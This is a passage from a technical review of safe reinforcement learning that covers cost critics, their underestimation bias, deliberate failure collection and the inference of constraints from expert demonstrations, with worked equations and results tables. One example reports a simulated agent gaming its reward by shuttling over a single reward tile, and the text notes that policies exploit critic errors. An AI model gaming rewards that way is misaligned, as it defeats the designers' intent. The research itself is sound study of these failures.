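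These images were clean simulator renderings, so the test did not show how the models handle the blur and invented objects that a learned world model produces. Even on these clean images, the error rates were high compared with the 15% at which Kazantzidis and colleagues' agent failed, though the comparison is rough because one study used single scenes and the other used pairs of clips. Tabbara and colleagues judged the models too unreliable to define what their safety filter should avoid, so they trained the filter with distances computed by code.

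## Cost critics trained on more failures or pushed towards higher estimates

A robot that needs time to stop needs a cost critic as well as labels for single scenes. The critic gets few direct labels, so for most states it learns from its own prediction about the next state. An error about one violation can therefore affect every state that leads to it.

### How one missed violation spreads backwards

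Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic to estimate the discounted probability that the agent will fail at some point in the future. Let $I(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. If action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, where the policy would choose $a'$, the critic moves its estimate towards

$$I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

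This is a form of the Bellman update, which most reinforcement learning uses to carry information back from later states to earlier ones.

Suppose the robot drives straight over the northern edge and $\gamma = 0.9$. The fall has a value of 1, so the three steps before it, counting backwards, should get 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If a cost classifier supplies $I(s)$ and misses the fall, the fall and all the steps before it get 0. Even if the label is correct, earlier steps take more updates to reflect the fall, since each update carries its value back by only one step.

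A critic can also come out too low when every label is right. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* traces this to the way an agent reduces its cost. When it is over budget, it moves towards the actions with the lowest predicted cost, and the lowest of several noisy predictions is usually too low:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'} \big(Q(s',a') + \epsilon_{a'}\big)\Big] \le \min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

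For example, take two actions that both have a true cost of 0.5, and let each prediction be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. The lower prediction is 0.3 three times out of four and 0.7 otherwise, so it averages 0.4 instead of 0.5. The Bellman update then passes this error back to earlier states. In tests of two standard algorithms, the critics' predictions were consistently lower than the average cost of 1,000 actual runs. More failures in the data would make the predictions less noisy, but some bias would remain as long as the agent keeps choosing the action with the lowest prediction.

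### Failing on purpose

The most direct way to get more failures is to cause them. In 2017, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta crashed a drone on purpose and used the results to train a classifier that judged whether a direction was safe to fly in. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, cite this work as an inspiration for their method, which learns limits on an agent's actions from good and bad examples. They count an action as bad if it causes a crash or makes one inevitable, such as accelerating after the last point at which the agent could have braked. The labels therefore mark danger before the crash happens, so a critic doesn't have to trace the crash back to earlier actions. However, it is often hard to tell whether an agent could still have recovered, so a separate learning process has to estimate which actions were too late.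 On collision-avoidance tasks, agents with these learned limits earned higher rewards in fewer rounds of training.

Srinivasan and colleagues instead let the agent fail where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot with a person nearby, and then reuse the critic on a harder task. During this first stage, the agent deliberately picks actions whose predicted risk is just below the limit, which produces data close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

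Too many failures from early training can also mislead the critic. The agent acts almost at random at first, so even a cautious step is often followed by a reckless one and a fall. A critic trained on all of this experience would overestimate the danger of the cautious step. The researchers therefore train it mostly on recent runs, in which the critic has already filtered out the riskiest actions.

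On the new task, the agent considers only actions with a predicted risk below a threshold, usually 0.1. If there are none, it takes the one with the lowest risk. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in simulation on three kinds of task:

| Task | Cheap version | Harder version | Result on the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal past two lava pits | Same map | Same map | Fell in about 1% of the time |
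| Four-legged robot walking | 0.3 metres per second | 0.4 metres per second | Fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as without the critic |
| Robot hand turning a cube | Quarter turn | An eighth of a turn further | Dropped the cube least often, but earned less reward than without the critic |

In each task, both versions involved the same kind of failure. A robot that has fallen over at 0.3 metres per second has already learned most of what a fall at 0.4 looks like. The safety proof likewise assumes that the first round of data covers every state and action in the second. The researchers list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a problem for future work. A drone that has crashed into many objects may still misjudge obstacles unlike any it has hit.

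The discount factor can also hide a danger that the critic has learned correctly. Srinivasan and colleagues mostly used $\gamma = 0.7$. A certain fall seven steps ahead then has a value of $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, which is under the threshold of 0.1, so the critic labels it safe. Suppose the robot on the plateau moves at 2 metres per second and chooses ten actions a second. The critic would first flag the fall six steps, or 1.2 metres, from the edge, but the robot needs 2 metres to stop. A short horizon was evidently good enough for the tasks in the table, but anything with more momentum would need a longer one.

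### A second policy that looks for violations

A critic that trains alongside the agent has the same difficulty as the overseer in Pong, because a safer agent supplies fewer violations to learn from. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the safety paradox. Their critic estimates $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. If $N$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the estimate is an average over $K$ runs, they prove that its expected relative error is at most

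$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, the value in their experiments, and $K = 25$, the bound is about 7% if a violation comes after 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If a safer policy raises the average to 100 and the standard deviation to 25, the bound is more than 1,200%. This is only an upper limit on the error, and it rises partly because the error is divided by a much smaller true value. The proof that $\sigma$ rises with safety also covers only states that are far from a violation and from which the policy will eventually commit one. The bound covers errors in either direction, so it concerns the critic's accuracy in general, not optimistic extrapolation specifically.

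The proposed solution is to train a second policy to violate the constraint. Once the critic classifies more than 95% of the states in recent data as safe, this second policy collects half of the new samples. The total number of samples stays the same.

Mixing in these samples would normally distort the critic, which is supposed to predict what happens under the main policy. Yang and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. Each sample from the second policy gets a weight that reflects how likely the main policy would have been to take the same actions up to that point:

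$$w_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{main}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{second}}(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

If the main policy is half as likely as the second policy to take each of ten actions, the weight is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. With these weights, violations count no more on average than they would in the main policy's own data. But the critic trains on many violations with small weights instead of a rare one with full weight, so its estimate is less noisy. If the two policies differ too much, the weights shrink to almost nothing and the extra violations add little to the critic's training. The researchers therefore penalize the second policy for moving too far from the main one.

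They tested the method on 14 simulated navigation and running tasks. With one policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples in nearly every task. The second policy raised this share about tenfold in most of them. The critic's errors also became smaller and clustered around zero. Here are some of the results from the end of training, with the number of steps in violation per run:

| Task | Violations, one policy | Violations, two policies | Reward, one policy | Reward, two policies |
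|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| SafetyHopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |

This is the best evidence so far that a shortage of violations makes a critic worse, because both versions used the same algorithm and the same number of samples. Not all the differences are reliable, though. In PointPush, the result with two policies varied between training runs by more than its average.

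Collecting more violations did not always help either. When Yang and colleagues let the second policy start once half of the states looked safe, the average cost was about 20 times higher than when they waited for 90%. They suspect that the data had shifted too far from the main policy. Doubling the permitted distance between the policies also raised the average cost about 20-fold, and in one task, where a car pushes an object, it eliminated nearly all of the reward.

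Keeping the policies close together limits what the second one can discover. In the plotted runs, the main policy steers around a hazard and the second cuts straight through it, which helps the method learn the shape of hazards along the usual route. If the main policy never drives north, the second has little freedom to go there, and any violations it did find would get tiny weights. The method is also meant only for simulators, where a violation does no damage, so it can miss any danger that the simulator leaves out.

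### Raising the cost of actions the policy favours

Where more failures would be too expensive, researchers can push the critic to overestimate. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do this by adding a term to the critic's loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

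Here $D$ is the stored data, $\pi$ is the current policy and $y$ is the usual Bellman target. The second half is ordinary training. The first half lowers the predicted cost of actions in the data and raises the predicted cost of actions the policy would choose. If these are the same actions, the two effects cancel.

If the critic were a simple table with one entry for each state and action, the lowest loss would be at

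$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_D(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is the share of times that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ in the data. Suppose the robot drove north from a certain spot in 10% of its recorded visits, and its policy now goes north half of the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the predicted cost of going north rises by $0.05 \times (5 - 1) = 0.2$. The predicted cost of going south, which fell from 90% of visits to 50%, drops by about 0.02.

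This penalty directly counters an agent's tendency to exploit a critic's errors. If the critic rates the northern edge as safe and going there brings a high reward, the policy shifts towards it, and that shift raises the predicted cost of going there. If the robot then goes north several times without an accident, the action becomes common in the data and the penalty shrinks.

But the size of the penalty depends on how unusual an action is, not how dangerous it is. A new route across a meadow gets the same increase as a new route over a cliff. If the data contain no failures, the penalty is the critic's only source of cost. It also applies only at states in the data. The critic can learn a higher cost for turning north from a familiar spot, but once the robot has reached an unfamiliar one, any increase in the estimated cost there depends on how the network generalises.

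Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering around traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and walking on four legs. The method cut the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better rewards. A rival that used an ensemble of 20 critics also got close to zero failures, but later in training. The results were nearly the same for $\alpha$ values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

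The agent still failed sometimes when the researchers set the permitted failure rate to zero. They acknowledge that this is expected, because the agent learns about failure only from a signal it receives when it fails, and the critic is inaccurate until it has been trained on a few failures. The failure rate took about 500 runs to drop below the chosen limit.

The method also has a proof that the probability of failure stays within the limit, but the proof is hard to apply to these experiments. Even ignoring sampling error, and using the paper's worst-case constant, it requires an average overestimate of more than

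$$\frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\delta$ limits how much the policy can change in one update. With the paper's settings of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to 28. The critic's estimates cannot go above 1. The proof helps to explain why an upward bias is useful, but it did not guarantee the safety of these agents.

Overestimates can also be so large that every action looks too dangerous and the agent cannot move. To avoid this, the agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if that is above the threshold. As with the Blocker in Road Runner, the agent still takes a fatal action if it has the lowest score, and raising every score by the same amount would not change that choice. The lowest of 100 noisy predictions is also likely to be too low.

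### Adding cost near past violations

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* raises the critic's estimates more selectively. Its method keeps a memory of unsafe states from the policy's most recent round of experience, and adds cost to any state that resembles them. To compare states quickly, it first compresses each one into a shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves distances. If $l_i$ is the distance from the current state to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in the memory, the added cost is

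$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

which the method then rescales to keep training stable. If all ten neighbours are identical to the current state, $c^I$ is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1.

The critic trains on the true cost plus $\beta c^I$. The weight $\beta$ rises when the critic underestimates the costs the agent incurred on recent runs, and falls when it overestimates them. It also shrinks during training so that the critic can converge to the true cost.

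The researchers tested the method on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, training for 10 million steps on each with a cost budget of 25 per run. The method exceeded the budget far less than the alternatives in the navigation tasks and stayed within it throughout training in the running tasks. It earned similar or higher rewards than the alternatives. Its cost predictions also started much closer to the true costs and gradually converged on them.

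The researchers replaced the memory-based cost with a fixed cost of 3, 5 or 15 everywhere. Rewards fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. So the improvement depended on where the method added cost, not just on higher estimates. This fits the point that adding the same cost to every action does not change their ranking.

The memory corrects the critic's underestimates of dangers that the agent has already met, but it can do very little about dangers the agent has never met. If all the stored violations come from the southern cliff, the northern edge is far from all of them, so $c^I$ is close to zero there. Adjusting $\beta$ does not help either, because the adjustment compares predictions only with costs on routes the agent has taken. If the compressed states include the robot's position, even an identical cliff in a new place could look like a different situation.

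The method may also have a problem once the agent behaves well, because the memory holds violations from the most recent policy, and a policy that commits none adds nothing to it. Lipton and colleagues kept old accidents for this reason. The method limits how much the policy can change in each update, which should slow any drift back towards danger, but the experiments did not test what happens after a long period without violations.

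The memory can be filled from existing recordings instead of the agent's own accidents. The researchers suggest this for self-driving cars, where collecting unsafe states is too expensive. A car could then avoid situations like those in which other cars have crashed, provided that the recordings include the crashes and the distance measure rates similar situations as close.

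## Inferring forbidden states from experts who never enter them

A learner can infer a danger from recordings without accidents if they show an expert giving something up to avoid it. For example, if the expert takes a longer route when a shorter one seems open, the learner can label the shorter route unsafe even though nobody has driven it. The learner has to know what the expert was trying to achieve and which routes the robot could physically have taken, and the expert has to be good at the task.

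### What a detour reveals

Divide part of the plateau into cells one metre wide, and call five cells in a row A, B, C, D and E. The robot can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and the expert wants the shortest safe path from A to E. The straight path is 4 metres long. Instead, the expert moves diagonally into the row above, follows it for two metres, and comes diagonally back down, which takes $2 + 2\sqrt{2} \approx 4.83$ metres. The only shorter path is the straight one, so something on it must be unsafe. If $O(z)$ is 1 for an unsafe cell and 0 for a safe one, then

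$$O(B) + O(C) + O(D) \ge 1 .$$

This rules out only one of the eight possible combinations, the one in which all three cells are safe. The detour can't show which cell is unsafe, or whether more than one is.

Watching the same trip again would add no information, but watching a different trip might. Suppose the expert also drives from B to D and goes around C. B and D must be safe because the expert starts in one and stops in the other, so C is the only cell left that could explain the detour.

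*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* turns this argument into an algorithm. It collects one such inequality for every shorter path, sets $O(z) = 0$ for every cell the expert entered, and searches for maps of unsafe cells that satisfy all of these conditions. The researchers tried it on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations there are $2^{25}$ possible maps, or about 33.6 million. For each demonstration, they listed every shorter path and counted the maps that remained:

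| Demonstrations | Maps left, using only the expert's safe paths | Maps left, also using the shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the expert had never entered eight of the cells, which could be labeled safe or unsafe in $2^8 = 256$ ways. The shorter paths determined the labels of six. At least one of the other two is unsafe, but more demonstrations could not show which, or whether both are, because no trip on this grid has a shorter path that crosses only one of them.

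In larger problems there are too many shorter paths to list, so the algorithm samples them. It starts from one shorter path, shifts it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it shorter and drivable, and repeats. Each sampled path becomes an unsafe example, which the recordings lack.

To identify an unsafe state, the algorithm can move one point of the demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If this gives a shorter path, the new point must be unsafe, because the expert has shown that the others are safe. This works only near the boundary of a forbidden region. If the robot moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, a path that touches the region at a single point has to enter and leave in consecutive steps, so that point lies within $\Delta x$ of the boundary. The method provably cannot guarantee that any deeper state is unsafe.

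The interior of the forbidden region may not matter much, because the robot has to enter this outer shell before it can go deeper. But the method usually identifies only part of the shell. When the goal is the shortest path, no shortcut enters a long straight edge at just one point, so a long straight cliff would be among the hardest dangers to locate.

The choice of trips also matters. The algorithm can combine demonstrations of different tasks, provided that the same places are forbidden in all of them. With a simulated car, it learned less about the lower part of one obstacle because, for most trips, few drivable shortcuts between the start and end points crossed that part. On the plateau, a thousand trips between objects in the south would reveal nothing about the northern edge. The record would have to include at least one trip on which going over that edge would have looked like a good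 shortcut.

### The smallest set of constraints that explains the data

Real people don't always take the very best route, so a single detour is weak evidence. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the expert as someone who usually prefers better routes but sometimes takes worse ones. A trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ has probability

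$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

if it is allowed, and 0 if it is forbidden. $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the allowed trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If a constraint forbids trajectories with total probability $m$, each remaining trajectory becomes $1/(1-m)$ times as likely. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without forbidding anything the expert did.

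Suppose we would expect 60% of runs to cut across a corner in the south, but ten demonstrations all go around it. Forbidding the corner makes each demonstration 2.5 times as likely, and all ten together about 9,500 times as likely. Now suppose we would expect only one run in a thousand to go near the northern edge. Forbidding the edge makes the ten demonstrations only 1% more likely. We would expect the expert to stay away from the north even without a cliff there, so its absence is almost no evidence of one.

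But even a tiny gain is still a gain. If nothing limits the size of the constraint set, the most likely explanation is always that everything the expert didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most probability, and stopping when the next improvement is too small. They measure the improvement by how much closer the predicted runs come to the demonstrated ones, which for a constraint that removes probability $m$ works out as $-\ln(1-m)$. In their main examples the threshold is 0.1, so the method adds a constraint only if

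$$m > 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095 .$$

The method therefore leaves a danger unmarked if fewer than about one in ten expected runs would meet it. More demonstrations would not change this, because the measure is designed not to depend on how many there are. The method also treats a place as safe by design unless avoiding it requires an explanation.

In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, agents had to travel from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. One of the true rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. Hardly any agent would want to make that move, so the method did not identify the rule from 100 demonstrations.

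Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method found an obstacle in the middle but did not mark all of its cells. The marked cells were enough to make a walker with the same start and goal unlikely to enter the others, but they would do less to keep out a walker approaching from another side. A lower threshold could have marked the rest of the obstacle, but it could also have added to the method's three false alarms.

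### A neural network that learns from its own shortcuts

A grid stops being practical when a state has dozens of dimensions. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of constraints with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output is close to 1 for an allowed state and action and close to 0 for a forbidden one. Training alternates between two steps. An agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraints, and the network then compares the agent's runs with the expert's. Its weights move in the direction

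$$\text{average over expert runs of } \nabla \ln \zeta(\tau) \;-\; \text{average over agent runs of } \nabla \ln \zeta(\tau),$$

where $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the outputs along a run. This raises the output where the expert goes and lowers it where only the agent goes. If the agent finds a shortcut that the expert never used, the network learns to forbid it, and the agent has to look for another.

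The agent's search for errors is useful here because each exploit becomes a training example, but the search has to happen in a simulator. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges, one of which has a lion on it in the real world but not in the simulator. The agent can cross the lion's bridge in simulation any number of times, and it learns from the expert's detour over the other bridge that it shouldn't.

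The two averages cancel when the agent behaves like the expert, so learning stops once the agent has no higher-reward alternative. A region that neither of them visits never contributes to lowering the output. Anwar and colleagues also add a penalty proportional to $|1 - \zeta(\tau)|$, which favours the fewest constraints that explain the data. This probably pushes the prediction for unvisited states further towards "allowed".

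The preference for few constraints can help a learned constraint transfer to other robots. The researchers trained a four-legged robot in simulation with a rule against going too far backwards, then used the learned constraint for two other robots, one with a different body and one with two disabled legs. Both earned roughly as much reward as the expert and committed no violations. Constraints from two alternative methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less than ones trained to ignore the rule. Unnecessary constraints may lower reward on a new task even if they do little harm on the original one.

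In another test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track collecting rewards, but it could collect more by moving back and forth over a single reward tile. The experts drove around the track as intended. Because they did not take the higher reward, the learner inferred that moving back and forth was forbidden. This rule blocked a loophole that the designers had not thought to close.

### Picking violations out of a mixture

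An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut also passes through many safe states, so labelling its whole run "unsafe" can cause false alarms like those in Chirra and colleagues' method. Here, no person has labelled the individual states or the run as a whole.

Positive-unlabeled learning is a set of methods for data of this kind, in which some examples definitely belong to one class and the rest are a mixture. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, treat the expert's states as definitely safe and the agent's as the mixture. They first train an ordinary classifier to tell expert states from agent states. They then assume that every truly safe state in the combined data has the same probability $f$ of having come from the expert. This gives

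$$P(\text{safe} \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{expert} \mid s)}{f} .$$

Suppose $f = 0.4$ and the classifier gives a patch of grass a 30% chance of being an expert state. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier would label the patch unsafe, even though it has a $0.3/0.4 = 75\%$ chance of being safe. The correct threshold is half of $f$, or 0.2, the value the researchers used in two of their three tasks.

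$f$ relies on the strong assumption that, within the safe area, the agent visits places in roughly the same proportions as the expert. If the agent often takes a safe path that the expert rarely used, the method may label that path unsafe. If the threshold is too low, the method may miss real violations.

Peng and Billard also found that the network forgets dangers it has inferred. Once the network has blocked one shortcut, the agent moves to another. The new runs contain no examples of the first shortcut, so the network can start labelling it safe again. Lipton and colleagues described similar forgetting, but of recorded accidents rather than inferred dangers. To counter this, Peng and Billard store some of the states that look most unsafe in each round and keep training on them. Without this memory, accuracy on an irregular obstacle rose and fell throughout much of training.

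Their comparison with Anwar and colleagues' method also shows that a policy's safety is indirect evidence about the constraint function it was trained with. They reran an earlier test in which a plain classifier had led to much worse behaviour, and found that its constraint was about as accurate as the better method's. The difference came from how the agent used the constraint. The classifier scored states that both the expert and the agent visited at about 0.5, so the agent kept accumulating a small cost in safe places. With a budget of zero, the weight $\lambda$ on that cost kept growing until it overwhelmed the reward. Lowering the classifier's threshold to 0.2 raised the reward to the better method's level.

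A second version, in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024), drops the assumption about proportions. It keeps only the agent's runs whose reward exceeds the expert's by some margin, and measures how far each state in those runs is from the nearest demonstrated states. It treats states beyond a chosen distance as reliable violations and trains a classifier to separate them from the expert's states. For example, if one of these runs passes through states 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 metres from the nearest demonstrated states and the limit is 0.5 metres, only the last becomes an unsafe example.

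The limit is essentially a guess about how far the expert stayed from the danger. If it is zero, the method treats almost every undemonstrated state on those runs as a violation. A large limit leaves a gap between the demonstrations and the closest unsafe example, and the true boundary may lie anywhere in that gap. Peng and Billard partly fill it by adding, from each run, the state closest to the violations they have already picked. In four tests, including one with a robot arm that had to keep away from cups, the method produced more accurate constraints and safer policies than the alternatives. But it still learns about a danger only if the agent finds a high-reward run through it.

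### Imagined shortcuts near the expert's path

Both versions require an agent to search for shortcuts. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead looks for them in a world model trained only on safe demonstrations. Starting from a state in a demonstration, the method predicts the results of the expert's next 24 actions and of a randomly changed version of them. If the changed actions are predicted to earn more reward, the method uses that imagined run as an unsafe example.

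A short run can look good only because it postpones the bad part, so the comparison includes an estimate of the reward still to come:

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(s_h, a_h) + \gamma^H V(s_H),$$

where $H = 24$ and $V(s_H)$ is the most that an agent could safely earn from the final state onwards. If there is no safe way to continue, $V$ is minus infinity.

The researchers prove that if an imagined run has a higher $J$ than the expert's, it must contain a violation somewhere, provided that the expert is perfectly optimal and both the world model and $V$ are exact. If there were no violation, an agent could follow the changed actions for 24 steps, continue in the best safe way, and safely earn more than the expert. That would contradict the assumption that the expert's run is the best safe one.

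In practice, the method estimates $V$ from the rewards that the experts went on to earn, so its data include no states without a safe continuation. An imagined run that ends with the robot heading straight for the cliff could therefore get a high value and an "unsafe" label before any violation occurs. Strictly speaking, the label is wrong, but it might help keep the robot out of an infeasible state.

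The imagined runs show where the danger might be, but not exactly where it begins. For that, Zhang and colleagues use a mathematical description of the best point under a constraint, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. In one dimension, with position $y$, reward $r$ and a constraint that requires $c(y) \le 0$, they are

$$r'(y) = \lambda\, c'(y), \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(y) = 0 .$$

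Suppose the reward rises by 2 for every metre the robot goes north, but the expert always stops at $y = 10$. Then $\lambda\, c'(10) = 2$, so $\lambda$ cannot be zero and $c(10)$ must be zero, which puts the boundary at $y = 10$. If the reward had been flat there, $\lambda$ could have been zero, and we would have learned nothing about the constraint from where the expert stopped.

Applying the full conditions to whole trajectories made training unstable, so the researchers used a simplified version for single steps. They also tested what each half of the method does by itself. The table shows the share of states in a separate set of recordings that each version labeled safe:

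| Task | Truly safe | Imagined runs only | Optimality conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, joint limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position limit | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

The network was too optimistic in four of the five tasks when trained only on the expert's states, and it forbade everything when trained only on imagined violations. Training on both made it somewhat too cautious in every task, but it could still miss violations. In the task that limited the Ant's joints, it gave a randomly chosen unsafe state a worse score than a randomly chosen safe one only 62% of the time.

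The learned constraints still led to much safer behaviour than those from ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings that may contain violations. The number of violating steps per 1,000 fell from 87.5 to 2.8 in the first task and from 83.0 to 54.3 in HalfCheetah, with the other three tasks in between. In four simple mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. The researchers marked the worst-scoring 15% of the map as unsafe for both methods, so this comparison tests whether the predicted danger is in the right place more than whether the network would set the right threshold.

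The results on the five robot tasks may look better than they would elsewhere, partly because of the data used to train the final policies. The constraint network was trained on no violations, but the policies learned from 200,000 other recorded steps that could include some, after the network had filtered out the steps it classified as unsafe. A laboratory with only safe recordings would not have this additional data.

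Unsafe states are also common near the expert's path in these tasks. At least 92% of the imagined runs that the method selected included a real violation. But in Walker, 74% of the states in the other recordings were violations, so unsafe states were easy to find. In both speed-limit tasks, the agent earns reward for going faster, so almost any improvement on the expert breaks the rule. A rare danger that lies far from the expert's path, or that offers no extra reward, would be much harder to find with random changes to 24 actions.

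### Capping the value of unfamiliar states

An agent can also use safe demonstrations without inferring a constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead changes the agent's estimates of future reward. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ came from the demonstrations. The agent learns from the ordinary reward in familiar states and mainly from a penalty of $\ln \phi(s)$ in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is about −2.3 when the probability is 10%.

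The method also caps the value of unfamiliar states. For each one, it finds a matching demonstrated state and estimates the future reward $\hat{Q}$ of the expert's action there. The training loss then includes

$$\big(\max(Q(s,a), \hat{Q}) - \hat{Q}\big)^2 ,$$

which is zero unless the agent expects to do better than $\hat{Q}$. If the expert's action is worth 10 and the agent thinks that an unknown shortcut is worth 30, the loss pulls the estimate down towards 10. This uses the same reasoning as the detour on the grid. If the shortcut were really worth 30 and safe, the expert would probably have taken it.

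Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, all without violations. They compared their agent with an unconstrained one and with a variational method that infers a distribution over possible constraints. Each cell gives the average cost of violations, followed by the reward:

| Task | Unconstrained agent | Capped values | Inferred constraints | Human |
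|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 49 / 27.5 | 34 / 5.3 | 63 / 21.9 | 0 / 11.4 |
| Point Circle | 392 / 58.8 | 29 / 27.1 | 5 / 26.3 | 0 / 24.3 |
| Car Button | 299 / 19.5 | 70 / −3.8 | 35 / −14.1 | 0 / 14.1 |
| Car Push | 245 / 1.5 | 57 / −0.6 | 56 / −9.1 | 0 / 7.5 |

Capping the values reduced violations in all four tasks, but the human demonstrators earned more reward in three of them without breaking any rules. Inferring constraints worked very well in Point Circle, where the rule is to stay between boundaries. In Point Goal, where the robot has to avoid several small obstacles, it was no safer than using no constraints. These agents also learned by trial and error in the simulator, so they broke rules during training even though the demonstrations contained no violations.

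The cap itself may account for little of the improvement. Without it, the average cost in Point Goal was 29 instead of 34, although the results varied much more between the three training runs. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost to 45.

When the researchers repeated two tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, the balance between safety and reward got worse for nearly all the methods. They suspect that people's strategies changed between recording sessions, so that similar states came with conflicting actions. Extra recordings may also help little because, as the grid example suggests, repeating trips that people have already demonstrated adds little information about where the danger is. A few trips with new goals might be more useful than hundreds of repeats.

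### Mistakes about the expert or the reward

An expert who takes a needlessly long route makes safe places look forbidden. If the learner knows that demonstrations may be up to a fraction $\delta$ longer than the best safe path, it can allow for this by counting a path as unsafe only if its length is below

$$\frac{\text{length of the demonstration}}{1 + \delta} .$$

For the 4.83-metre detour, a margin of 10% gives a limit of 4.39 metres, so the 4-metre path still counts as unsafe. A margin of 25% lowers the limit to 3.86 metres, and nothing can be inferred from the detour. The margin prevents false alarms but also discards evidence of real dangers.

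*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* tests a softer rule on demonstrations from people steering a simulated car around an obstacle. The rule treated any path more than 10% better than the person's as certainly unsafe. For smaller improvements, the probability of being unsafe fell linearly to zero. The method still found part of the obstacle, but its overall error was the highest of any experiment.

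If an expert enters a forbidden cell in even one demonstration, Scobee and Sastry's method treats that cell as safe, because it can never select a constraint that any demonstration violates.

Misjudging the reward can cause either error. Suppose the straight path from A to E crosses soft sand, which takes as much effort to drive on as 5.5 metres of firm ground, and the expert takes the detour because it is easier. A learner whose reward function leaves out the sand will infer a danger that isn't there. Now suppose the ground is firm and C is unsafe, but the learner's reward function wrongly includes a penalty for sand. That penalty is enough to explain the detour, so the learner misses the danger.

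Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of an imperfect reward by replacing the true reward function with a neural network trained to predict it. The figures are steps in violation out of 1,000:

| Task | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward with matching slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint limit | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, joint limit | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
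| HalfCheetah, position limit | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, speed limit | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

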